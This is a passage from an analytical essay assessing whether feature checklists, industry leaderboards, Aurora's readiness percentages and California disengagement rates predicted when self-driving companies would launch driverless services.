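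The checklists also fail to predict when a single company will go driverless. Google had no driverless passenger service until almost nine years after it finished its list. Musk gave a lead time with a list, but it was too short by a factor of at least five.

It is harder to test whether checklists rank companies correctly, because few companies published comparable ones. Mcity (2020) noted that only a few had submitted the voluntary safety report NHTSA asked for. Six teams completed DARPA's course, so a checklist item for finishing it would not have distinguished between them.

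### Scoring the whole industry

The consulting firm Navigant Research, later part of Guidehouse, published leaderboards that scored companies on the same ten criteria. These covered technology but also partners, production strategy, distribution and "staying power". In the April 2017 edition, Ford ranked first, General Motors second, Waymo seventh and Tesla twelfth, with Baidu near the bottom.

Navigant's ranking was a poor predictor of which companies would run cars without drivers. Ford's partner, Argo AI, carried its own employees without safety drivers in 2022 but shut down that October, before opening a driverless service to the public. Waymo launched a driverless service before any of the six companies ranked above it, and Baidu now runs driverless taxis in China. Navigant's criteria rewarded factories and sales networks, which matter for selling cars but did little to help companies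 make them driverless.

The 2020 edition did much better. It ranked Waymo, Ford, Cruise and Baidu as the top four and Tesla last. Waymo, Cruise and Tesla later opened driverless services to the public in that order, although a random ordering of three companies would be right one time in six. When the 2020 edition came out, Waymo had also been carrying invited riders without safety drivers for months, so its first place reflected a visible lead. Guidehouse's 2023 edition put Mobileye above Waymo, even though Waymo had been running a public driverless service for more than two years and Mobileye had none.

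None of these scores could be used to predict dates. Tesla ranked last again in 2023, yet it removed the monitors from its first cars less than three years later.

### What a tick recorded

Each list had a different standard for ticking off an item. Google's team ticked off a route after driving it once, Waymo listed a competency when it had a set of tests for it, and Tesla ticked off a function as soon as it shipped. None of the lists gave a success rate.

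The checklists also listed items one at a time, but in traffic they occur in combination. *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements*, a 2021 report for NHTSA by Rao, Deosthale and colleagues, describes a driving scenario using five groups of details: the starting setup, the environment, the main other vehicle, the surrounding traffic and the state of the car itself. If each group had only ten possible settings, a simple merge would have 100,000 versions. Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describe the number of scenarios in which hazards could arise as "potentially infinite" in *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*.

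Cruise's accident in October 2023 shows how a car can perform a listed skill at the wrong moment. The fourth item on the federal list is moving out of the travel lane to park, for reasons such as reducing risk. After hitting a pedestrian, the Cruise car stopped. It should have stayed where it was, but it tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

PATH's researchers also deliberately left out most of the skills a car needs to recover from its own faults. Nowakowski and Shladover distinguished competency, which is how well a car deals with the road around it, from functional safety, which is how well it deals with internal failures. The auto industry's standard for functional safety was written for cars that always had a driver available as a backup. Several of Waymo's 19 additions partly fill this gap by covering sensor and computer faults, weather beyond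 the car's abilities, and reaching a safe state when the car can't leave its lane. These skills are easy to overlook during testing because the safety driver handles such situations.

### Did an empty box rule out early deployment?

The people who drew up the competency lists never claimed that a car was ready once it had every item. Nowakowski and Shladover called the minimum competencies "necessary, but by no means sufficient". NHTSA called its 28 competencies an "example set". The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, described competencies as a "directional indication" of safety in its guide to evaluating them (AVSC 2021). On this view, the lists should be judged by whether a missing item correctly indicated that a company was not about to launch.

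Feature checklists predicted the early cases correctly. Nobody had shown that DARPA's 2007 cars could handle pedestrians or traffic lights, and no city service followed for many years. Tesla had no city-street software at the end of 2019 and did not go driverless in 2020. But hardly any company launched a driverless service in those years, so a forecaster who always answered "not yet" would have done just as well.

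Some companies launched with checklist items still missing. High-speed merging is second on the federal list, but Cruise opened a service in which the cars could not exceed 30 miles per hour. Waymo's 2017 report gave driving in snow as an example of a skill needed for year-round service in northern states, but Waymo opened in Phoenix. Aurora's first driverless trucks ran before they had been validated for night or rain. Each company narrowed its operational design domain until the missing skill no longer mattered. NHTSA's policy allowed this because it let the full list vary with the domain and asked companies to explain why they considered any competency inapplicable. A missing skill therefore rules out only the domains that require it, and a forecaster who waited for every box to be checked would have predicted these launches too late.

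Even a skill the domain requires may be unreliable at launch. Waymo's list included school buses in 2017 and again in 2020. Yet in the case Koopman cites, Waymo's cars later failed to stop for school buses while the company was carrying paying passengers without drivers. An honest assessor would not have checked off that skill, but the cars were on the road without it.

The defense also depends on the list having the right items. The federal list covered pedestrians at intersections, at crosswalks and on the side of the road, but it had no separate item for someone crossing elsewhere. Waymo added one to its own list in October 2017. Five months later, an Uber test car with a safety driver killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing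 outside crosswalks. Testing against Waymo's list would have exposed this gap, but a car could have passed all 28 federal items and still had it. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 without ever launching a driverless service, which makes this the strongest example for the claim that a missing skill is a warning.

Under California's new rules, a company that wants a permit must submit a safety case, not just a list of skills. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Inside Global Tech, the evidence must address at least 14 safety areas, and the DMV will judge its substance, with outside technical help if necessary.

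## Percent-complete figures, from "90 percent done" to Aurora's trucks

Programmers joked about percent-complete figures long before anyone applied them to cars. In 1985, the computer scientist Jon Bentley published a rule, credited to Tom Cargill of Bell Labs, that the first 90 percent of the code takes 90 percent of the development time and the remaining 10 percent takes the other 90 percent. A project that fits this "ninety-ninety rule" takes 80 percent longer than planned.

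Tarek Abdel-Hamid examined the same pattern in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management* (1988). In a project with the syndrome, reported progress rises on schedule to 80 or 90 percent and then creeps upward until the work is finished. Abdel-Hamid simulated a software project and traced the problem to two causes acting together. Managers underestimate the job at the start, and for a long time they can't see how much their team has accomplished, so they judge progress by the resources it has used. Suppose a team allows 50 weeks for a job that will take 80. In week 45 it reports that it is 90 percent done, but it has finished only 56 percent of the work. The last 10 percentage points of reported progress will take another 35 weeks.

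Executives of self-driving companies have also quoted percentages, some of miles driven and others of technology developed. In September 2013, Elon Musk told the Financial Times that Tesla's cars should be able to drive themselves for 90 percent of miles within three years. Such a car would still need a driver for the other 10 percent, so the forecast could have come true without a single driverless ride. Tesla's first driverless ride came more than 12 years after the forecast. In July 2019, Bryan Salesky, the chief executive of Argo AI, told the New York Times that Argo and many of its rivals had developed about 80 percent of the technology needed for routine use, but he warned that the last 20 percent would be much harder. Argo was less than three years old, so at its average pace the remaining work would have taken about eight months. Instead, Argo shut down in 2022.

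Figures from interviews are hard to test because they aren't based on a list of tasks. Aurora is a much better case study because it published a checklist, a percentage and a measure of human help for the same software on the same road, and its trucks started running without drivers on a known date. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, previously worked on Google's project.

### Fourteen capabilities

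Aurora began releasing driving capabilities in numbered beta versions in about October 2021. Aurora's *Delivering the benefits of self-driving technology safely, quickly, and broadly* (2022), a slide presentation, has a roadmap of 14 key capabilities, nine of them ticked. The nine included getting around closed lanes, abandoning a lane change, pulling over to the shoulder and responding to road debris. The five not yet ticked were following lanes made by temporary barriers, responding to active emergency vehicles, returning from the shoulder, recognizing that the truck had been in a collision, and detecting conditions outside its operational design domain.

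Aurora completed those capabilities within months. Its *Fourth Quarter 2022 Shareholder Letter* (2023) describes a December release that covered barriers, emergency vehicles and returning from the shoulder. The last two capabilities followed in the first quarter of 2023, and Aurora (2023) announced that the system was "Feature Complete." The company defined this as having implemented every capability necessary for launch and removed all "policy interventions", the situations in which its own rules required the human operator to take over.

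Driverless operation began on April 27, 2025, about 25 months after the list was complete. In the February 2023 letter, Aurora said it planned to spend the rest of that year refining and validating the software, and to launch by the end of 2024. Its stated lead time was therefore about 21 months, a much more accurate estimate than the one year Musk allowed between completing Tesla's features and full self-driving.

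Aurora's figures on road debris show how much work can remain after a company ticks off a capability. In September 2022, Aurora enabled its trucks to detect and avoid debris. During the next quarter, according to the company, better detection cut operator interventions caused by debris by about 70 percent. The roadmap had only one tick for the capability, so it could not show this improvement.

### A percentage for the safety case

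Aurora used a percent-complete figure for its safety case to show progress on the remaining work. The case starts from the claim that the company's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora supports that claim with five others: the vehicles are safe in normal driving, they are safe when something breaks, they are safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, the company fixes the safety problems it finds, and the company is trustworthy. Engineers divide each of these into narrower claims until they can support them with evidence.

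Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* describes how the company recreated in simulation the fatal collisions involving heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 cases, Aurora's software could have been driving the vehicle that started the collision, and Aurora concluded that the software would have prevented all 29 crashes.

The Autonomy Readiness Measure is a weighted measure of how complete the claims are for the Dallas–Houston lane. It counts finished work rather than time spent, so it should be less prone to the 90% syndrome than an ordinary progress report. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) calls Aurora the only company in the industry to publish such a figure. The measure therefore can't be used to rank companies, but it can still be tested as a predictor of Aurora's own launch.

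The forecasts in the table use the simplest method, which is to extend a straight line through the two latest readings until it reaches 100 percent. The readings for the first three quarters of 2023 are assumed to be end-of-quarter figures.

| Reading | Readiness measure | Straight-line completion date | Compared with the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 44% | | |
| Second quarter of 2023 | 65% | Late November 2023 | 17 months early |
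| Third quarter of 2023 | 84% | Mid-December 2023 | 16 months early |
| Mid-January 2024 | 93% | Early April 2024 | Nearly 13 months early |
| End of October 2024 | 97% | Early June 2025 | Nearly six weeks late |
| End of January 2025 | 99% | Mid-March 2025 | Nearly six weeks early |
| April 2025 | 100% | | |

An investor following the measure in the autumn of 2023 would have seen it rise by 21 points and then by 19, an almost constant pace that would have brought it to completion around the end of the year. The last 16 points took nearly 19 months, more than seven times as long as they would have taken at that pace. The slowdown also fits the ninety-ninety rule fairly well. Aurora introduced the measure in about August 2022, it reached 93 percent 17 months later, and the final seven points took another 15 months.

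The last two forecasts look good, but the first of them was partly luck. Before rounding, the rise from 93 to 97 percent could have been anywhere from three to five points, so the forecast for early June could have fallen anywhere between late March and early October 2025. A measure that moves one or two points at a time is too coarse to predict precisely when a project will end, even when the end is close.

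### Why the last seven points took 15 months

Aurora's explanation was that the truck was not finished. A truck with no driver needs backup systems for braking, steering and power, because nobody on board can make up for a failure. In February 2024, Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2024) reported that the company had prototypes of the truck it meant to launch but was still waiting for the final version. The company said it would close the last 7 percent of the safety case for the software and the truck together.

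The percentage of tasks completed doesn't show how long the remaining tasks will take. Suppose a safety case has 100 claims of equal weight, and seven of them require a truck that will arrive in a year. However fast the engineers close the other 93, the figure will stay at 93 percent until the truck arrives, and their earlier pace doesn't help predict when that will be. Percentage scores for general AI call for the same caution, because the missing points may depend on something nobody has built yet.

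However, the truck doesn't explain the whole delay. When Aurora introduced the measure, it estimated that the software would be ready at about 95 percent and that the remaining 5 percent would depend on the vehicle. In January 2024 the measure was still two points below that software threshold. A year later, Aurora attributed the rise from 97 to 99 percent to software claims, and some software claims stayed open until April 2025. Aurora had planned to close the software part of the case by the end of 2023, so it finished about 16 months late.

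The software may have been harder to validate than Aurora expected, or engineers may have had less reason to hurry once they knew the truck would be late. In the February 2024 letter, Aurora said it was aligning its software and launch milestones to allocate resources efficiently, which fits both explanations. The published percentages don't help distinguish between them because they combine software and vehicle claims in a single number.

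Regulators had little to do with the wait, since Texas already allowed driverless trucks. But a federal rule requires someone to place warning devices, such as reflective triangles, behind a truck within 10 minutes of a breakdown on a highway, and a driverless truck has nobody aboard to do it. Aurora asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead, and regulators refused in December 2024, about two years later. Aurora said the refusal would not delay the launch because it had other ways to comply on a lane as busy as Dallas–Houston. The roadmap mentioned a solution for warning devices under operations, not among the 14 driving capabilities, so a reader who checked only those capabilities would have missed it.

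### Loads that needed no help

Aurora's third measure, the Autonomy Performance Indicator, is the percentage of miles on the launch lane, driven on commercially representative trips, that required no support from the operator in the truck or anyone else on site. Miles driven with remote input count as successes. So do miles on which a person helped but Aurora's later analysis, including simulation, found that the help was unnecessary.

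For the last quarter of 2023, the indicator was 99 percent, but only 62 percent of loads completed the trip without needing support, according to Aurora. The two figures are consistent because the support was concentrated in short stretches. By the end of January 2024, Aurora's trucks had carried 4,300 loads a little over a million miles, or about 230 miles per load. One percent of that distance is just over two miles. If all the supported miles came from the 38 percent of loads that needed support, those loads averaged about six supported miles each. Six miles barely change a mileage percentage, but a truck with nobody in the cab would have had to wait for someone to arrive.

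At the start of 2024, Aurora could truthfully report that it had all of its features, 93 percent of its safety case and 99 percent of its miles. The share of trouble-free loads better showed how much work remained, because customers buy completed trips. Aurora made that share its main performance target for 2024. It expected the share to reach about 90 percent by launch, but never 100 percent, because a flat tire always needs someone on site.

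Progress toward 90 percent was uneven. Aurora reported that 79 percent of loads went through without support in the last quarter of 2024, and blamed a software problem in the first two weeks. Without those weeks, the figure was 88 percent. If the company carried the same number of loads every week, only about 30 percent went through without support in those two weeks. The readiness measure rose by two points between the end of October and the end of January, and did not indicate that a single faulty release could cause such a large drop.

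In the first quarter of 2025, 88 percent of all loads needed no support. The figure was 95 percent for loads that ran on the software release chosen for launch, and Aurora compared this higher figure with its 90 percent target. That is reasonable, since the launch release would drive without an operator, but it means the improvement from 79 to 95 percent is partly due to a change in which loads Aurora counted.

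The share of trouble-free loads predicted the launch better than the readiness measure had in 2023, but not well enough to set a date. A straight line through the two fourth-quarter figures, 62 and 79 percent, reaches 90 percent in July 2025. Leaving out the bad fortnight moves that to December 2024. The launch fell between those two dates. This forecast was not possible until the second figure was available, and by February 2025 Aurora had already announced that it would launch in April.

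The indicator is also a weak measure of safety. Aurora designed it to penalize on-site support because that would be the most expensive kind of help, and a flat tire counts against it as much as a near miss. The share of loads needing help fell from 38 to 5 percent, which is less than a tenfold reduction, or one nine. Aurora delivered about 1,500 loads between early February and early May 2025. By the rule of three, even if none of them had needed support, Aurora could have concluded only that fewer than about one load in 500 would need it.

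Mileage could not show that Aurora's trucks were safe either. They had covered just over 3 million commercial miles by early May 2025, about a hundredth of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to assess safety in terms of road deaths. The safety case therefore had to rest mainly on engineering analysis and tests. Urmson (2025) reported nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests in *Updating Our Driverless Operations*.

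### A launch four months late

Aurora's announced date predicted its launch far better than an extrapolation of its percentage did. In February 2023 the company promised to launch by the end of 2024, a wait of 22 months, and it launched about four months late. The trend in its readiness measure in autumn 2023 would have put the launch 16 months too early.

Aurora's launch date was a better predictor than its completion percentage because it took into account information that the percentage left out, especially when the truck manufacturers expected to deliver. The schedule also had a full year of slack between finishing the software case and launching, so a software delay of about 16 months delayed the launch by only four. This one company's record shows that a good schedule can contain information that a completion percentage lacks, but not that companies' promises are generally reliable,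 since others have missed their announced dates by years.

### What 100 percent covered

The completed safety case applied to one freight route, in daylight and clear weather. It allowed sustained winds of up to 25 miles per hour and gusts of up to 35. The trucks could pull two types of trailer and ran between Aurora's own terminals outside the two cities. Readers can't interpret a figure of 100 percent without knowing these limits, because a narrower domain has fewer hazards to cover.

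Aurora widened the domain fairly quickly. It began driverless runs at night in July 2025 (Aurora, 2025) and opened a 600-mile lane from Fort Worth to El Paso in October, according to its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). It had planned both steps for the second half of 2025. It had also planned to validate driving in rain and heavy wind in that period, but FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reports that by the autumn it expected to finish in January 2026. The fleet also grew more slowly than planned. Aurora had anticipated tens of trucks by the end of 2025, and Urmson later lowered that to 10, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025).

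A more serious setback, reported in Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025), came less than three weeks after the launch. PACCAR, which made the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person in the driver's seat because the base vehicle contained certain prototype parts. Aurora had sometimes carried an observer in the back of the cab and now moved that observer to the front. Urmson maintained that the trucks did not need this to be safe and that the observer would not operate them. But Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) notes that the observer would be able to intervene if necessary.

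Aurora's readiness measure had reached 100 percent the month before, meaning that Aurora had judged all its claims closed, including those about the vehicle. PACCAR, the vehicle's manufacturer, still wanted a human in the seat. The figure was Aurora's assessment of its own argument, and PACCAR, which had its own reputation and legal exposure to consider, was free to demand more. Its request does not necessarily mean that the trucks were unsafe, but it does show that completing the list did not settle whether they would run without a human on board.

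Aurora kept calling its miles driverless after the observer moved up to the driver's seat, although trips with an observer there are not driverless operation. Its total was just over 6,000 miles at the time of the move, and it announced 100,000 in October 2025 and nearly 440,000 by the end of June 2026. Most of the later miles probably had someone in the front seat, so Aurora's total is not directly comparable with Waymo's.

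Aurora got around the problem by using a different truck. Its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes a plan to introduce a fleet of International trucks that would not need the observer in the second quarter of 2026. The company had to close its safety case again for the new truck and hardware, and Aurora (2026) announced the launch in July. If that is the true start of lasting driverless operation, Aurora missed its original date by almost 19 months instead of four, and its readiness measure reached 100 percent 15 months too early.

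That summer, Aurora had 10 driverless routes and 25 trucks in operation, only a handful of them the new model, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Urmson expected a couple of hundred trucks by the end of the year. Volvo planned to begin driverless operation with Aurora's system in the first quarter of 2027, while PACCAR's chief executive said the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its trucks.

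## Disengagement rates in California

While Aurora chose its own measures and graded itself, California chose disengagements as the measure and for more than a decade required every company testing self-driving vehicles in the state to report them. A disengagement occurs when a test vehicle leaves autonomous mode because of a failure or for safety. Journalists and investors divided each company's test miles by its disengagements and treated the result as a score. In early 2020, Claims Journal described the filings as the only standardized measure of self-driving technology available to the American public.

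### What companies had to report

California began requiring disengagement reports in 2014. Under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, a company had to count an event if the vehicle left autonomous mode because of a technical failure, or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Routine takeovers, such as to park for lunch, did not count. For each event, the company had to give the type of road, explain the cause in plain language, and state who or what had ended autonomous mode. It also had to list each vehicle's monthly autonomous miles. Reporting years ran from December to November.

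The exemptions removed much of the data a forecaster would want. Companies left out driving in other states, on private roads and in simulation, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Waymo drove nearly 2 million autonomous miles in 2017, the year it began testing with an empty driver's seat near Phoenix, and The Robot Report put the California portion at 352,545. Companies also left out anything done under a deployment permit, so a passenger service could drop out of the record just as it became important. AB 3061, a bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session, would have extended reporting to deployed cars, but the exemption still applied in February 2026.

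Systems below SAE Level 3 were exempt too, so Tesla barely appears in the reports. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) counts 182 Tesla disengagements in 550 miles in the 2016 reporting year, or one every three miles. Tesla did no reportable testing in 2017. In 2019 it reported a single 12-mile drive around its Palo Alto headquarters, with no disengagements. Tesla's customers were meanwhile using its "Full Self-Driving" software, but *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) explains that this counted as Level 2 driver assistance.

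### Miles per disengagement

Published disengagement rates for the same company and year often differ. Crowe's article gives AutoX, a Chinese robotaxi company, both 20,367 and 20,637 miles per disengagement for 2020. The first figure is correct, because AutoX reported two disengagements over 40,734 miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives Waymo's rate as about 30,000 miles per disengagement in 2020 and about 60,000 in 2023. But according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024), Waymo reported 212 disengagements over 3,669,962 miles with a safety driver in 2023, or one every 17,311 miles.

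The table therefore uses reported miles and events where possible. Cruise's 2018 figure is calculated from the 134 percent rise that Claims Journal reported for 2019. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Reporting year | Waymo | Cruise | Zoox | Apple | Baidu | AutoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,244 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 5,170 | 65 | – | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 5,596 | 1,214 | 160 | – | – | – |
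| 2018 | 11,017 | About 5,200 | – | About 1 | – | – |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 | 1,596 | 118 | 18,050 | 10,685 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 | 1,627 | 145 | – | 20,367 |
| 2021 | About 8,000 | About 41,700 | – | – | – | About 50,100 |
| 2022 | – | Nearly 96,000 | – | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 17,311 | No events reported | 177,602 | 142 | – | No events reported |

Some of the best figures are based on very few disengagements: six for Baidu, four for Zoox in 2023, and one for AutoX in 2021. An analyst quoted in Choi's *California DMV Stats Reveal Autonomous Driving Safety Efforts* pointed out that a second disengagement would have halved AutoX's score. If disengagements happen at random, one in 50,100 miles is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 9,000 to 2 million miles per disengagement, at 95 percent confidence. Waymo's narrow lead over Cruise in 2020 could also have been due to chance.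 Waymo had 21 disengagements and Cruise 27, which puts Waymo's true average between 20,000 and 48,000 miles and Cruise's between 20,000 and 43,000.

### Did the rates rank companies correctly?

The rates distinguished fairly well between companies that had a chance of reaching driverless testing and those that didn't. Crowe lists 29 companies for 2020, ten of them with more than 1,000 miles per disengagement. Six of those ten later appear among the companies California had allowed to test without a safety driver: Waymo, Cruise, AutoX, WeRide, Nuro and Zoox. None of the other 19 held such a permit in February 2024. If the rates were unrelated to readiness, the chance of all six being in the top ten would be about 1 in 2,300.

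That somewhat overstates the rates' predictive value. The 1,000-mile line is easy to draw after the fact, and several of the six already had their driverless permits in 2020, so the rates partly reflected the situation at the time. California permits also don't capture launches elsewhere. Aurora, at 330 miles per disengagement, was among the 19, but it was running driverless trucks in Texas less than five years later.

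Very low rates were the most informative. Four companies (Mercedes-Benz, Bosch, Cruise and Tesla) drove fewer than ten miles per disengagement in one of the first two reporting years. Cruise reached driverless operation the fastest, in about six years, while Tesla took more than nine. By early 2024, neither Mercedes-Benz nor Bosch had a permit for driverless testing in California. Apple drove between 118 and 145 miles per disengagement in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and in 2024 it gave up on building a car. A forecaster could safely have ruled out a launch within the next few years for a company with a single-digit rate, but the same forecast would have been right for nearly every company in that period.

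Among the leading companies, ranking by disengagement rate was close to useless for predicting driverless operation. In 2021, Waymo came seventh, behind companies including AutoX, Cruise and the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi. In 2023, Zoox drove ten times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo, but it drove only 11,263 miles without a safety driver, compared with Waymo's 1.19 million. Cruise had the best rate in 2022, at nearly 96,000 miles per disengagement. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after the crash in San Francisco, and Cruise reported no disengagements for that reporting year.

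The industry average was worse still. In 2017, a dozen companies drove 507,126 miles with 2,304 disengagements, or one every 220 miles. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* reports that John Simpson, the group's privacy director, considered that not nearly safe enough for deployment anytime soon. This was a fair description of most companies, which without Waymo averaged about 69 miles per disengagement. But Waymo averaged 5,596 miles and was already sending cars out in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat.

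### Dates and lead times

A forecaster could not get a date from a disengagement rate without knowing what rate was good enough, and nobody knew. Human crash rates were the obvious benchmarks. *What do California disengagement reports tell us* puts them at roughly one minor collision every 100,000 miles and one police-reported accident every 500,000. Waymo's rate had just nearly doubled, from 5,596 miles per disengagement to 11,017. If it had kept doubling every year from November 2018, it would have reached 100,000 miles in early 2022 and 500,000 in spring 2024. Waymo began driverless rides for invited passengers in Phoenix in the summer of 2019, when its California rate was about 13,000 miles.

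The comparison fails partly because most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. In its first report, Google listed 272 technical failures and 69 occasions on which the driver chose to take over. Its simulations indicated that 13 of these events, or one in 26, would have led to a crash, according to Consumer Watchdog's *The Most Common Reasons Real Drivers Seize Control*. If the same ratio had held in 2019, a rate of 13,219 miles per disengagement would have meant a crash about every 350,000 miles without the safety driver, which is in the range of human drivers. The ratio may well have changed by then, and the annual rates don't show whether it did.

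Lead times were better than one might expect. The next table gives them, measured from the end of the first reporting year in which each company passed a given disengagement rate to the day it opened a driverless service to the public.

| Miles per disengagement | Waymo passed it in | Wait until public service, Phoenix | Cruise passed it in | Wait until public service, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
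| 1,000 | 2015 | 58 months | 2017 | 50 months |
| 5,000 | 2016 | 46 months | 2018 | 38 months |
| 10,000 | 2018 | 22 months | 2019 | 26 months |

These waits vary far less than those for feature checklists, which ranged from three to 13 years. But they cover only two companies, and their similarity depends on what counts as the start of driverless operation. Waymo began regular rides without a safety driver about eight months after reaching the 10,000-mile mark. Cruise gave its first driverless ride with a passenger in autumn 2021, about two years after reaching the mark. If Waymo's empty-seat tests of November 2017 count, it started driverless operation a year before reaching the mark. Waymo took five and a half years from the mark to open its San Francisco service to everyone.

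Other companies passed 10,000 miles and never opened a service in California. Argo AI passed that mark in 2020 and shut down two years later. AutoX passed it in 2019 and launched in Shenzhen, where it became the first company in China to offer driverless robotaxi rides to the public, according to Choi. A forecaster who applied the two-year rule to every company above the mark would have been wrong about most of them in California.

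The disengagement rate was most misleading just before Waymo began driverless rides in San Francisco. Waymo's miles per disengagement fell from 29,945 in 2020 to about 8,000 in 2021, a rate nearly four times worse. The DMV published the 2021 figure in February 2022, and the next month a Waymo engineer rode to work in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel.

The likely explanation, which Choi's analyst offered as speculation, is that Waymo had moved much of its testing into San Francisco, with its dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians. The mileage figures are consistent with this. Waymo drove about 2.3 million miles in California in 2021, up from 629,000 in 2020, and 8,000 miles per disengagement implies roughly 290 disengagements. If Waymo had repeated its 2020 driving exactly, with 21 disengagements, the additional 1.7 million miles would have produced about 270, or one every 6,300 miles.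 Streets that caused about five times as many disengagements per mile would therefore account for the entire decline in miles per disengagement, with no change in the software.

### Forecasting the next disengagement

Statisticians have had more success with the narrower question of how often a company's cars will disengage in the near future. Banerjee and colleagues analyzed the first 26 months of reports, covering 144 cars, 1.1 million miles and 5,328 disengagements. They plotted each car's disengagements per mile against cumulative miles, both on logarithmic scales, and found a correlation of −0.87. Companies that had driven further had lower rates. Some of that correlation arises because miles are used to calculate both quantities, and some because Waymo had both the most miles and the best cars. The median rate for Waymo's cars fell nearly eightfold over the period but was not yet leveling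 off near zero, and Banerjee and colleagues judged that the whole industry was still in a "burn-in" phase.

Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, used a standard model of how software improves as engineers fix it. In the Musa-Okumoto model, each failure leads to a fix that lowers the failure rate by a constant proportion. If λ₀ is the initial rate and θ sets the size of each improvement, then after μ failures the rate is

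λ = λ₀ · e^(−θμ)

and the expected number of failures after τ miles is

μ(τ) = (1/θ) · ln(1 + λ₀θτ)

Differentiating gives the rate after τ miles:

λ(τ) = λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θτ)

After enough driving, the disengagement rate is close to 1/(θτ), so each tenfold reduction in the rate takes ten times as many total miles. This matches the long-tail model's most favorable case, a = 0.

Merkel fitted the model to the first two-thirds of the months in Waymo's and Cruise's data and compared its predictions with the rest. The predictions were broadly right, though a little low for Waymo and a little high for Cruise. Waymo's later record followed the pattern through 2019. Its total mileage in California grew about tenfold between the end of 2015 and the end of 2019, and so did its miles per disengagement. The pattern broke in 2020, when total mileage grew by 15 percent and miles per disengagement more than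 doubled. In 2021 total mileage grew by almost half, but miles per disengagement fell back below the 2018 level.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier paper by Zhao and colleagues, tested eight such models on 528 Waymo disengagements. Most gave predictions that were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, so the researchers corrected each model using its past errors. The best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If disengagements occur at random, this implies an average of about 10,000 to 11,500 miles, close to the 11,017 Waymo reported for 2018 and not far below the 13,219 for 2019.

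Zhao and colleagues recommend these models for planning tests but warn against using them to decide whether a car is safe. An update can make the car worse even when the overall trend is falling. If the latest release made it much worse, the model would keep predicting improvement until the failures appeared in the data.

From December 2017, companies had to give the exact date of each disengagement, which allowed finer analysis. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) modeled 479 disengagements by 482 cars over the following two years, adjusting for how far each car drove. It found falling rates at Waymo, Cruise and Pony.ai and a constant rate of about 0.6 per 1,000 miles at Zoox. All of Pony.ai's early disengagements came from two cars that had hardly been driven, so its apparent hundredfold improvement may be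 misleading.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reanalyzed the same data by company and month, allowing for disengagements that come in clusters. Cruise's disengagement rate fell by about 7 percent a month and Pony.ai's by about 14 percent. Waymo's fell by 2 percent a month, which was too little to distinguish from no change. Yet Waymo was the one that started regular driverless rides during those two years, in Phoenix, while Cruise, whose rate fell much faster, took two more years to start them.

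*Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) reports a similar pattern for Waymo's test cars in San Francisco between April 2019 and November 2022. Disengagements caused by software problems rose, then fell sharply after about six months. The paper's growth model fitted this pattern too poorly to be useful for forecasting. Disengagements caused by perception errors did not become rarer with time or distance, and they became more frequent in cars that had driven more than 18,000 miles. Waymo removed the safety drivers in the middle of that period. Either it had other evidence that those errors were tolerable, or the causes that companies entered on the form were a poor guide to what mattered.

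### What else moved the rate

The companies criticized the measure, usually with good arguments, but they sometimes promoted their own results on it. In January 2020 Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise, called it "a myth" that disengagements give a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial deployment. A year later Cruise publicized its 28,520 miles per disengagement and announced that it had gone the last three months of 2020 without a reportable one. Its average was more than 60,000 miles in the second half of 2020 but about 41,700 for all of 2021. Waymo presented its 2018 rate as a sign that its cars were getting better at handling unusual situations, but by early 2020 it was denying that the metric offered relevant insights into its system. Jim McPherson, a lawyer quoted by Claims Journal, found some of the industry's objections valid and others "disingenuous".

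The strongest objection concerned the choice of roads. A company could improve its rate by staying on quiet suburban streets and would worsen it by seeking out difficult ones. Waymo's post on the 2018 figures acknowledged that new territory and new skills would bring disengagements, and called these a good thing because they exposed problems to fix. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco for much the same reason. The rate is therefore hardest to interpret when a company is about to expand, because it starts again from a worse level in each new domain.

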